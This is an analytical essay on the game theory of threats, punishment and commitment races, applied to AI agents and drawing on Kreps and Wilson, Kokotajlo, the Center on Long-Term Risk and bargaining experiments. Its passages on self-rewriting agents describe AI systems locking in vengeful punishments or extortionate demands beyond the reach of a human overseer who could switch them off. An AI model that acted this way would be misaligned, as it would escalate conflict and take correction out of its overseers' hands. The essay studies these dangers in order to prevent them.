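Bob is in a worse position than the chain store. In Kreps and Wilson's main case, a fight costs the chain less than it gains from deterring one rival. If Bob refuses and punishes, he loses $10,000 more than if he had yielded, and each later threat he deters saves him only $1,000. Kreps and Wilson find that reputation can still work with such payoffs if enough encounters lie ahead. Bob would have to deter more than ten later threats to come out ahead. If he values later encounters less than earlier ones, their condition for discounting implies that he must value each at least about 91 per cent as much as the one before. He also needs another $10,000 each time, so a target ruined by the first executed threat would never benefit from its reputation.

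A reputation is also easy to lose. In Kreps and Wilson's model, sharing a single market proves that the chain is weak, so even a weak chain fights hard to avoid sharing. They acknowledge that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is.

Threateners can build reputations too. Kreps and Wilson studied a chain that repeatedly faces the same rival, where each suspects that the other may be strong. A weak player on either side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will give in first, which Kreps and Wilson compare to the game of chicken. Each round of fighting makes both look tougher, until one gives in or both turn out to be strong. In a simplified version of the model, once both sides are randomising between holding out and giving in, neither weak player expects to gain anything, because the chance that the other gives in only just offsets the losses from holding out. If one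 side instead meets a series of opponents who each play once, those opponents have little reason to fight for a reputation. Reputation should therefore protect a long-lived target from passing threateners better than it protects two long-lived agents from each other.

These results depend heavily on what the players are unsure about. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and they point out that game theory provides no way to choose it. In one later variant of their model, the chain has a small chance of being able to bind itself in advance, but rivals cannot observe its commitments perfectly. Binding itself then brings no advantage, reputation no longer deters rivals, and Selten's paradox returns. Advanced agents could also remove the doubt. If every threatener can read Bob's code, sees that he never punishes at a loss,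 and knows that the others have seen it too, Bob cannot build a reputation for punishing.

Laboratory results are mixed. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had participants play a chain-store game with a series of eight entrants. Weak monopolists often fought the early entrants, even when the experimenters had not included any strong ones. But the results also contradicted several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model, so the participants may have fought for other reasons. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) caution that the experiment gave participants so few options that its results may not carry over to real markets.

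Deterrence worked much less well in Sundali's (1995) *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, where competitors entered in 459 of 550 trials (83 per cent). Some chain stores tried to deter them, mostly without success, though more entrants or higher payoffs might have changed this. Together, the two studies suggest that people will accept losses to look tough, but that others are not reliably deterred.

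### Automatic punishment

Bob could avoid the decision by connecting his button to a device that presses it as soon as Alice destroys his money. If Alice knows about the device before she commits, and she can't disable it, she faces the full cost of $2,500 whether or not Bob would want to punish her afterwards.

However, the device must survive the attack it is meant to punish. Abbink (2019) reports a laboratory game in which two players could spend money on weapons in each round. The player with more weapons could pay to strike, which nearly wiped out the other's earning potential and left it unable to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Deterrence also worked better when players could not see each other's weapons, perhaps because a player who can count the other's weapons knows when it is safe to strike. A target may therefore want to prove that its device works while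 hiding the device's location and how to disable it.

An automatic device also punishes by mistake. If Bob's goes off for no reason once in a hundred encounters, it costs him $10 and Alice $20 per encounter on average. That may be a reasonable price for deterrence, but if Alice has connected her button to a similar device that responds to attacks, a single false alarm destroys $13,500. No device can deter threats that Alice makes by accident, and punishing them makes each one more expensive.

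### Agents that rewrite themselves

An AI system might be able to commit itself by changing its own code. Before anyone threatens it, it could rewrite its decision procedure so that it will punish anyone who carries out a threat against it, no matter how much it loses by doing so.

Clifton's research agenda, in the version published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, describes a simple model of commitment through code, introduced by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. The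 threat to punish by defecting is credible even in a single encounter, because the program is already fixed when the other player's program reads it.

This credibility depends on the program staying fixed. An agent that can rewrite itself to become vengeful can presumably rewrite itself again after the harm, when vengeance would only leave it worse off. To bind itself, it must give up the ability to make the second change, and others must be able to confirm that no hidden copy, operator or successor could make the change for it. A human overseer who can switch off the punishment has the same reasons as Bob to do so.

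The Effective Altruism Foundation version of the agenda also points out that an agent may not do what its program outputs. Two robots may read each other's code and learn that each program outputs "cooperate", but neither can be sure that the other robot's arm will press the corresponding button. Similarly, Alice might learn from Bob's code that he has decided to punish her, but not whether his button is connected to anything. The agenda suggests cryptographic methods of proving physical facts as a possible remedy. It also raises the question of whether AI systems that expect to become harder to interpret will want to make commitments while others can still check them.

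### What punishment can sustain

Repeated encounters can make punishment credible without special devices. The central result is called the folk theorem because many game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. It applies to games that the same players repeat without end. If the players care enough about later rounds, almost any feasible outcome can be the average result of an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

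In some versions of the theorem, every punishment is subgame perfect, even if it hurts the punisher. Players punish an offender for a limited time and then reward those who took part. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target of punishment. Bob would then press his button because not pressing it would cost him more than $1,000 in later rounds. Selten's argument does not apply, because there is no last round to reason back from.

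The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose Alice and Bob meet in every round with a fresh $10,000 each. If neither has a button, neither can push the other below $10,000. If both have buttons, Alice can push Bob down to nothing and Bob can push Alice down to $8,000. In some equilibria, neither threatens the other. In others, Bob pays Alice almost everything he has in every round, or Alice pays Bob almost $2,000. The button Bob acquired to defend himself also lets him extort money from Alice.

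A dialogue by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor shows how bad such equilibria can be. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of their settings. Everyone wants it to be as low as possible, but everyone sets the dial to 99. Under their rule, if anyone chooses a lower setting than expected, everyone chooses 100 in the next round and then returns to 99.

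A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature from 99 to 98.31 degrees for one round, but the temperature in the next round is 100. Keeping the dial at 30 forever would also leave the prisoner worse off, because the others would stay at 100 and the temperature would be 99.3 degrees in every later round, instead of 99. Each prisoner also does better by joining in the punishment. Refusing to set the dial to 100 lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees at once, but causes another round of punishment at 100 degrees instead of 99. No prisoner can gain by acting alone, as long as each values the next round at least 70 per cent as much as the present one.

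A character in the dialogue argues that harmful punishments are worse than useless. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can already sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who defects. Adding a way to hurt one another lowers the worst outcome a player can be forced to accept, which adds bad equilibria but no good ones. The argument is strong when refusing to cooperate is enough of a penalty. If Alice expects to earn more than $1,000 from future trade with Bob, he may be able to deter her by refusing to trade. But if she doesn't need him, he has nothing to withhold, and only a punishment that harms her will make threatening him less attractive.

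The folk theorem shows that such equilibria are possible, but it doesn't predict that anyone will reach them. The example doesn't explain how the prisoners came to expect 99, and as the dialogue acknowledges, real agents who saw one prisoner repeatedly choose 30 might start to expect something different. But the same objection applies to peaceful equilibria, because the theorem doesn't explain why Alice and Bob would settle on peace either.

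### Cancelling the punishment

Suppose Alice has carried out her threat and Bob is certain to punish her unless they reach a deal. Pressing his button would cost her $2,000 and him $1,000, so both would gain if he agreed not to press it. If they split the $3,000 they save equally, Alice pays Bob $500, and each is $1,500 better off than if he had punished her.

The deal benefits both of them after the harm, but if Alice expects it, she is more likely to cause the harm. If she expects to settle for $500, a failed threat costs her $1,000 in total instead of $2,500, and the share of refusers needed to deter her rises from 2/7 to 1/2. If she expects Bob to let her off for nothing, the share returns to 2/3. The punishment deters her fully only if Bob can make her pay the whole $2,000.

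In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analysed whether players in repeated games would carry out promised punishments. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players might try to sustain cooperation by agreeing that a single defection will end it forever. But after a defection, both would prefer to go back to cooperating. If both expect this, neither is deterred from defecting, and the agreement collapses. Farrell and Maskin therefore looked for equilibria in which the players would never all prefer to switch to another part of the same plan.

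Some punishments pass this test because the punisher benefits from them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector can make amends by cooperating for a period while the victim defects. The victim earns more during this period than from ordinary cooperation, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. Bob's equivalent would be a button that transferred $2,000 from Alice to him instead of destroying it. He would press it if Alice carried out a threat, but he would also want to press it when nobody had threatened him, so Alice would need protection from false accusations.

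Bob could instead commit never to negotiate over a punishment. This would restore the deterrent, but if deterrence failed, the two sides could not negotiate to avoid the damage. Some proposals for limiting that damage rely on programs that renegotiate.

### Leaving punishment to others

Other agents could punish Alice on Bob's behalf. A group could do so even after she had ruined him, and its members could share the burden. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers what would happen if Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If they don't work together, she can threaten them one at a time without fear. If all ten retaliate whenever she threatens one of them, she has less to gain from each threat than she had with Bob, and just as much to lose.

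Each member of the group would rather leave the punishing to the others. Suppose punishing Alice costs $1,000 and saves each of ten potential targets $300 in losses from future threats. The group gains $2,000 overall, but a member who punishes her alone loses $700. Baumann expects the agents most vulnerable to extortion to contribute the most, because they have the most to gain.

Free-riding can erode punishment just as it erodes refusal. In a population where everyone refuses and nearly everyone punishes, those who refuse without punishing are as safe from deliberate threats as those who punish, and they save $1,000 each time a threatener executes a threat made by mistake. The group could punish members who fail to punish, as some versions of the folk theorem require, but someone would have to pay for that too.

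Agents also have to care about threats against others. Baumann distinguishes between disapproving of a particular threat and disapproving of threats in general. If Alice threatens something that only Bob values, other agents may not care what happens to it, so Bob can count on their help only if they object to extortion no matter who the target is.

A legal system could solve the free-rider problem by making everyone contribute. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible. They see great promise in trade between groups with different moral views, but think threats could undo much of the benefit. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals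 unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a small risk of threats being carried out could greatly reduce a future's value, because on many moral views bad outcomes count for more than good ones. Threats can also do harm without being carried out, because groups with better values may be less willing to make them and so may lose most of their resources to groups that are more willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. But it is not obvious to them that a legal system able to prevent threats reliably would be "mutually agreeable and stable", and they acknowledge that they have not studied the question in depth.

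Baumann's analysis suggests one reason for their doubt. He expects most agents to support measures against threats as long as they don't know whether they will be threateners or targets. An agent that is confident it will only be a threatener lacks this reason to support them. It may refuse to join the legal system, or join while it is weak and leave when it becomes strong enough to threaten the others safely.

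## The race to commit first

Where no legal system prevents threats, whichever side commits first, the threatener or the target, has the advantage. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this gives both sides a reason to commit as early as they can, and that agents rushing to do so may commit to something disastrous.

### Why agents would hurry

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about, so once Alice has bound herself to her threat, Bob gives in, even though she created this choice to exploit him.

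Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards because they give in to commitments that others have already made, unless giving in would harm their reputation too much. He also calls them bullies because they exploit agents that have not yet committed, if they expect those agents to yield without retaliating. When two such agents meet, the first to commit can control much of what the other does, whether they are making threats, dividing a resource or settling on one of several equilibria. He adds that repeated encounters need not remove this advantage, because the folk theorem allows very unequal outcomes.

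Each agent also has a reason to wait, because it can choose a better commitment after learning more about the world and the other agent. Both would gain if both thought longer. But an agent that keeps thinking may find that the other has already committed. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the prize grow, and each does best by ending it just before the other would.

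Suppose two agents could share a resource worth 100 now, and each round of thought raises its value by 10. If neither commits for five rounds, they split 150 and get 75 each. An agent that commits alone takes 60 per cent, so if it does this after four rounds, it gets 84 and leaves the other agent 56. The other agent can avoid this by committing after three rounds and getting 78. The same comparison applies to every earlier round, so each agent has a reason to commit at the start, when it knows least. If both commit then, they can't both get the 60 per cent they demand.

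This reasoning works backwards from a known last round, as in the chain-store game, and real agents may not follow it all the way. Kokotajlo makes the more modest claim that agents will weigh the value of learning against the advantage of committing early, and will commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

An agent could also commit to a whole way of making decisions. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when it later learns that doing so will leave it worse off. Becoming updateless is therefore like making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo sees strong incentives to do it early. He recalls that when he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he had no way to bind himself.

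### What counts as being first

In Kokotajlo's argument, "first" refers to what each agent has learned about the other, and clock time is only a helpful metaphor. Suppose Alice will lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource on Friday, and Bob works this out on Monday and settles for 40. Alice wins the race despite acting four days later, because Bob took her commitment into account when choosing his policy and she chose hers without considering his.

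Predicting others well can therefore be a disadvantage. Bob could avoid this by choosing a policy before thinking about Alice in detail, but he would be choosing with less information.

Kokotajlo expects the pressure to be especially strong in acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never meet or communicate reach deals by predicting one another. He thinks these agents cannot bluff, because others are in effect watching them think, and that they have a constant incentive to commit before thinking further.

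### Why artificial agents may be more exposed

Serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons not to rely on the same being true among AI systems. A person can't take on a lifelong commitment at will, but an AI system might do so by altering its code. It might also find it easier to convince others that the commitment is real. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against.

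Concern for reputation may restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. If one threat can do enormous damage, later encounters matter less. A system may also doubt that it will meet other powerful agents that would take advantage of a show of weakness. Kokotajlo adds that people make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, particularly where no authority can stop them, so AI systems should do better than people.

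Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Altered code binds an agent only if it cannot change the code back. An agent that cannot break its commitments also has more to lose from a foolish commitment than a person who can break an oath, so it should be more careful. The point about reputation is harder to answer, because a target ruined by its first refusal cannot benefit from a reputation for refusing.

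Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he isn't certain that the problem is a big one and doesn't claim that such commitments are the likely outcome.

### Two demands for 60 per cent

A research agenda published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026 describes how two AIs that want the same resource could clash. Each can build a successor agent that will demand 60 per cent of the resource whatever happens. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same. The two demands would then add up to 120 per cent.

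The table adds payoffs to this example. The resource is worth 100. Two agents with locked demands destroy all of it, and two flexible agents split it evenly. A flexible agent that faces a locked demand accepts the remaining 40.

| | B locks in 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a game of chicken. By locking in, an agent gains 10 if the other is flexible and loses 40 if the other has locked in too, so locking in is worthwhile only if the chance that the other has locked in is below 20 per cent. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent locks in 20 per cent of the time, so they clash 4 per cent of the time.

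Clashes become far more common if the agents lock in larger demands. If an agent that locks in demands 90, one that stays flexible gets only 10, so it risks little by locking in too. Each agent then locks in with probability 0.8, and they clash 64 per cent of the time.

Both AIs in the example can make conditional commitments, so each could promise to withdraw its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. If both did so, they could withdraw and split the resource evenly. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI may be reluctant to make this promise, because an opponent that expects it to back down can exploit this by demanding more.

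An agent that promises to withdraw gets 60 from a flexible opponent, 50 from one that has made the same promise, and only 40 from one that has locked in its demand. Locking in is therefore still the best reply to the promise, because it yields 60 instead of 50. If the opponent learns of the promise before choosing its demand, it can lock in 99 and leave the agent 1. The agents are back in a game of chicken, where promising to withdraw takes the place of swerving.

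### Why commitments lead to deadlock

Economists studied clashing commitments long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models two parties who announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing. Each may still demand a lot, hoping that it will be unable to back down and that the other will be able to.

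Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) uses a simpler version in which each party either can back down freely or can't back down at all. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of being unable to back down, and both learn whether the other can once they have made their demands. If both plan to ask for half, one of them could do better on average by asking for everything. There is a 16 per cent chance that it can't back down and the other can, in which case it gains the other half, and a 4 per cent chance that neither can, in which case it loses its own half. Otherwise, it can back down and accept the half on offer. Dutta shows that when the chance of being unable to back down is below 50 per cent, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

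Disagreement can also happen when each party is very likely to be unable to back down. In one of Dutta's equilibria, where each party learns only its own cost of backing down, a 90 per cent chance of being unable to do so leads both to demand 95 per cent of the total. Neither wants to ask for less, because accepting the other's terms would bring only 5 per cent. Neither can back down 81 per cent of the time, so they fail to agree.

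In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) studied parties who can make irrevocable commitments at a low cost. In the equilibria where neither party randomises, one party gets everything. In the only symmetric equilibrium, they are unlikely to agree.

For example, suppose 100 units are at stake, committing costs 1, and two parties who don't commit split the total evenly. If each party has a 0.98 probability of committing to demand everything, neither can do better by changing its strategy. About 96 per cent of the time, both commit and get nothing. On average each ends up with 1 unit, compared with 50 if neither had committed.

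In a 2008 article, Ellingsen and Miettinen considered attempts to commit that may fail. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q, independently of the other party's attempt. A party whose attempt fails has to back down when the demands clash. Committing still slightly reduces a party's payoff. In the only remaining outcome, both parties try to claim everything. They come into conflict whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability q², or 81 per cent at q = 0.9.

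The table shows why, using the same 100 units and a cost of 1. With q = 0.9, a party that tries to claim everything from one that waits gets it 90% of the time and otherwise splits the total evenly. Its average payoff is 95, or 94 after the cost.

| | Other party tries to commit | Other party waits |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to commit | 8.5, 8.5 | 94, 5 |
| Waits | 5, 94 | 50, 50 |

Each party does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so the game has changed from chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. The other party's attempt fails one time in ten, which is often enough to make competing with it worthwhile. When that attempt fails, a party that has committed gets the whole total, while one that waited gets only half. Both parties therefore try, and they average 8.5 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither had tried.

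Even a tiny loss from committing rules out a modest alternative, in which each party commits to demanding half and both are protected. A party facing a demand for half can get the other half without committing, so it avoids the loss by waiting. Once it waits, the other party does better by claiming everything.

With these payoffs, trying to commit is always better only if it also costs less than 100 × q(1 − q)/2, which is 4.5 units when q is 0.9 and about 0.5 when q is 0.99. Above that level, a party whose opponent will try to commit does better to wait, and the game is again one of chicken. Below it, conflict becomes more likely as commitments become more reliable, rising from 25 per cent when attempts succeed half the time to 98 per cent when they succeed 99 times in 100. If success is certain, a party can only lose by competing with an already committed opponent, and the equilibria in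 which one side takes everything return.

### What the result depends on

Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, list the conditions behind the 2008 result. Parties can commit only before they negotiate, they cannot take a commitment back, they give up little by committing, and their attempts to commit sometimes fail. Miettinen and Perea changed the model so that each commitment lasts for one round of offers, and in this version the parties always agree at once.

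The responder, who receives the offer, gains from this change. It commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait for another round. The proposer does not commit, which saves it the cost. If both value a payoff in the next round at 90 per cent of the same payoff now, the proposer's share approaches 47 per cent and the responder's 53 per cent, with nothing wasted, as the number of rounds grows and the cost of committing shrinks.

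*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) examines commitments that bind for a random length of time. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement when one of the commitments lapses. They divide the surplus more equally if commitments lapse more quickly. The deadlock is therefore temporary, but it can still do great harm if the agents fight in the meantime.

Dutta questions a different assumption in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, that a party is just as likely to hold firm after making a greedy demand as after a modest one. A greedy demand leaves the other side little to gain by conceding, so the other side is more likely to hold firm. Suppose one party demands 80 out of 100, the other demands 60, and either would lose 30 by backing down. The party that demanded 60 would get only 20 by conceding, which is less than the 30 it would lose, so it sticks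 to its demand. The party that demanded 80 would get 40, for a net gain of 10, so it gives way. Each party therefore wants to ask for a little less than the other.

In Dutta's version of this game, both parties face the same cost of backing down. This cost can take any value within a range, and each party observes it with a slight error. If the parties don't randomise their demands, they never disagree in equilibrium. Dutta reached a similar result in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, in which how firmly a party can commit also depends on what both sides demand. Bargainers reach agreement immediately if they know each other well enough to renegotiate any plan that both dislike.

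Locked code probably resembles the harsher models more closely. An AI system that has locked in a demand may be unable to back down no matter what it stands to lose, while one whose lock has failed may be able to back down without any loss. Dutta found that disagreement persists when the penalty for backing down is all-or-nothing in this way. A human operator who could override the system at some political or financial loss would restore the intermediate penalties that make agreement easier.

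The number of parties and the rule for reaching agreement also matter. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* extends the analysis to groups in which members can declare the smallest share they will accept. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the group wastes some of the surplus, whereas every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. This is plausibly because a majority can leave out a member who demands too much, and each member knows this. Two agents that can destroy each other's property are closer to the case of unanimity, because neither can go ahead without the other.

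People appear to use commitments less ruthlessly than the models predict. In Chlass and Miettinen's (2025) *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, participants who would receive an offer in an ultimatum game could first commit to rejecting low offers. This gave them the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game. They used their commitments to get more, but they asked for less than the theory predicted and less than proposers usually do. It is uncertain whether AI systems would show the same restraint.

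### Would capable agents wait?

Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to rewrite themselves may still rush to commit, even if they see the danger. In his view, they still have an incentive to influence others who may be learning about them, and they may have to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model supports the first point, since both parties in it understand the game perfectly and still try to commit.

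Conditional commitments could offer a way out of that prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could adopt a policy of waiting if and only if the other has the same policy, much as Tennenholtz's programs cooperate only with copies of themselves. Neither could then gain by trying to commit, because the other would notice and stop waiting. But this works only if each can verify the other's policy before anything irreversible happens, and in the 60 per cent example verification comes too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants researchers to prioritise developing commitments that help agents cooperate over those that merely lock in demands.

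Uncertainty gives agents another reason to wait. *Preemption or Wait and See?* models two parties who will share a surplus of unknown size. Each can commit to a demand before the size is known or wait until both can see it. If the surplus turns out too small to meet the early demands, negotiations break down. With little uncertainty, committing early is better whatever the other party does. With more uncertainty, the outcome depends on how likely the different sizes are and how much the parties dislike risk. Capable agents might therefore wait while they are learning a lot about what is at stake, but their incentive to commit grows as they have less left to learn.

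Racing to commit first also benefits an agent only if others are likely to give way. An agent that expects mostly stubborn opponents should stay flexible, as the 20 per cent threshold shows. But an agent trying to be first avoids finding out what its particular opponent will do, so it has to rely on a general estimate of how opponents behave. If two agents both underestimate how many others have already committed, they lock in their demands and discover the mistake afterwards.

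Kokotajlo also considers whether an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" might fall for many other arguments for hasty action, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes so but would not count on it.

### Committing without looking

An April 2025 essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), disputes that agents are short of time. An agent that plans to predict another by simulating it can decide when to run the simulation, so it can think for as long as it likes and commit itself before looking at what the other has done. The essay gives only one other deadline, the distant point at which the agent has used so much computing power on its decision that others can no longer simulate it.

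If both agents avoid looking, neither can exploit the other's commitment, but their demands may still clash. The essay's remedy is to make the penalty depend on the size of the clash. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each reduction triggers a smaller one, and the shares converge to 47 per cent each, so only 6 per cent of the pie is lost.

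The second penalty discourages greedy demands. If each agent only limited the other to 49 per cent, an agent could demand 70 and still get 49 from a firm opponent, and might get 70 from a timid one. Yudkowsky's proposal to refuse unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable has a similar purpose.

The losses grow quickly as demands increase. Under the same rule, two agents that each demand 55 per cent end up with 35 per cent each, and two that each demand 60 end up with 20. If both demand two-thirds or more, they destroy everything. The method therefore works only if agents can guess fairly accurately what others will consider a reasonable share. Superintelligent agents should manage this, according to the essay, but two agents with different standards of fairness might not.

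The essay's author soon became less confident. One worry was that an agent, while deciding what to commit to, might accidentally picture the other agent accurately and so learn too much. The author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, but a few days later found what might be a fatal flaw.

Suppose Bob has committed to refusing anything below half. He could add an exception for agents that committed to a harsh ultimatum without any idea of whether he would make exceptions. Refusing such an agent only destroys value, and his exception cannot have encouraged the ultimatum, so he seems to lose nothing by adding it. But if agents like Bob generally reason this way, an agent that commits to a harsh ultimatum without thinking about them will get what it demands, so agents will again be rewarded for committing before thinking.

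A commenter suggested this answer to the problem: Bob can refuse an ultimatum to punish the decision to make it, even if the agent that made that decision has since made itself unable to change its mind. If calculating agents often disguise themselves as thoughtless ones, others will learn to suspect every ultimatum, and the disguise will stop working. The essay's author thought this might be right but was no longer so sure that commitment races end fairly. They still thought the graded penalties might keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

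### Commitments that can be taken back

The boomerang protocol instead gives agents time to undo a clash between their commitments. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international registry, which records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent that made it can withdraw it before then. In the driving version of chicken, it is as if a steering wheel thrown out of the window came back once, and the driver had a last chance to catch it.

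Before the delay ends, each agent decides whether to keep or withdraw its commitment and publishes a cryptographic code that fixes the decision without revealing it. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's deadline is earlier.

Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 10 by daring while the other swerves, and loses 20 by swerving while the other dares. One second after the start, Alice commits to daring. Bob, who hasn't seen this yet, makes the same commitment a second later. The delay is one minute. Bob can submit the decision "withdraw unless Alice withdraws". If Alice keeps her commitment, he swerves and loses 20, and if she withdraws, he dares and gains 10. He never does worse this way than by keeping his commitment unconditionally, and he does 80 better if she keeps hers.

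Alice cannot make her decision depend on Bob's. If she withdraws, she loses 20. If she keeps her commitment, she gains 10 if Bob withdraws and loses 100 if he does not. Keeping it is better as long as the chance that Bob stays in regardless is below about 27 per cent. The expected outcome is that Alice keeps her commitment and Bob withdraws.

The decisions have to stay secret until they are final. If Bob could prove that he would dare whatever happened, Alice would have to withdraw, and the agents would start a new race to prove their resolve. Under the protocol, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so Alice could cancel Bob's if he showed her his decision to dare.

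Another rule lets agents improve on a hasty result. An agent with a later deadline can make a new offer and let the agent with the earlier deadline make its decision depend on that offer. Bob might offer to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if she gives up her commitment to dare. That would leave her with 11 instead of 10, and him with −1 instead of −20.

The protocol makes it less dangerous to rush, but the agent that publishes first still gets the better outcome. Agents could also get around the secrecy rule. Bob could announce that he will never back down, then authorise a trusted agent to submit that decision for him. Nobody could cancel the decision, because nobody else would know for certain what the agent had submitted, but Alice might still believe Bob's announcement. An agent that meets many opponents might also refuse to withdraw just to build a reputation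 for ruthlessness.

The hardest part is getting agents to use the system. It protects them only if none of them can make commitments more easily or convincingly outside it, and an agent that can has little reason to join. The system might have to be in place before anyone knows which agents would have this advantage.

The system also records clock time, which does not decide the race in Kokotajlo's argument. If Bob can predict that Alice will demand 60 per cent, he may give way before either of them has published anything. And if both have already changed their own code so they can never withdraw a demand, the minute's delay will not help them.

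## Disagreement over what deserves punishment

A commitment to punish can start a war even if the agent making it only wants to deter bullies. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. Because they commit early, neither knows what the other will count as bullying. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

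### Two standards of fairness

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division of a contested good as the fair or expected one. To apply the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the agents need to know which outcomes are feasible and what each agent would get if they failed to agree. An agent's gain is whatever it gets beyond that. The Nash solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the best outcome that gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain. An agent's largest possible gain is the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than if they had failed to agree.

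Suppose two agents divide a resource, and both get nothing if they fight. Agent 2's payoff, u2, equals its share. Agent 1's payoff, u1, is the square root of its share, so it benefits less from each extra unit than from the one before. Agent 1's share is therefore u1², which leaves agent 2 with u2 = 1 − u1².

The Nash solution maximises u1 × (1 − u1²), which peaks when 1 − 3u1² = 0, so u1 is 0.577 and u2 is 0.667. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could hope for. That maximum is 1 for both agents, so their payoffs are equal, and solving u1 = 1 − u1² gives 0.618 for each.

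| | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 38.2% | 61.8% |

If agent 1 insists that agent 2's share be 0.618 and agent 2 insists on 0.667, their claims add up to 104.9 per cent of the resource. Each asks only for what its own standard allows, and each sees the other as the aggressor. Either agent would lose about 7 per cent of the payoff it claims by conceding, but both would lose everything by fighting. An agent still free to choose would hold out only if it thought the other was at least 93 per cent likely to concede. An agent that has bound itself to punish unfair demands no longer makes that calculation.

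Careful agents could settle on either rule. As Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) note in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, both rules choose outcomes where no agent could gain without another losing, treat the agents impartially, and give the same answer whatever scale each agent uses to measure its payoffs.

The rules respond differently when the feasible outcomes change. Suppose something prevents agent 1 from ever getting more than 0.8. The Nash solution stays the same, because it already gave agent 1 less than that. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers agent 1's payoff from 0.618 to 0.554, because it depends on the most each agent could get, and agent 1's maximum has fallen.

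The Nash solution has a different drawback. It can leave an agent worse off when new opportunities arise. Suppose the best outcomes are (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75), (0, 1) and lotteries between neighbouring ones. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each agent 0.75. If (1, 0.7) then becomes possible, along with lotteries between it and (0, 1), both agents could gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 0.769, but the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), which leaves agent 2 worse off. In favour of the Nash solution, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that bargainers who take turns making offers will approach it as they become more patient.

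### Agents trained on different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained AI systems follow different standards. In one of their games, two players must choose the same option or get nothing. The first option gives them 4 and 1, which is the higher total, and the second gives each of them 2, which is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between the options gives the largest product of average payoffs. If the game were symmetrical, every impartial standard would recommend the coin toss.

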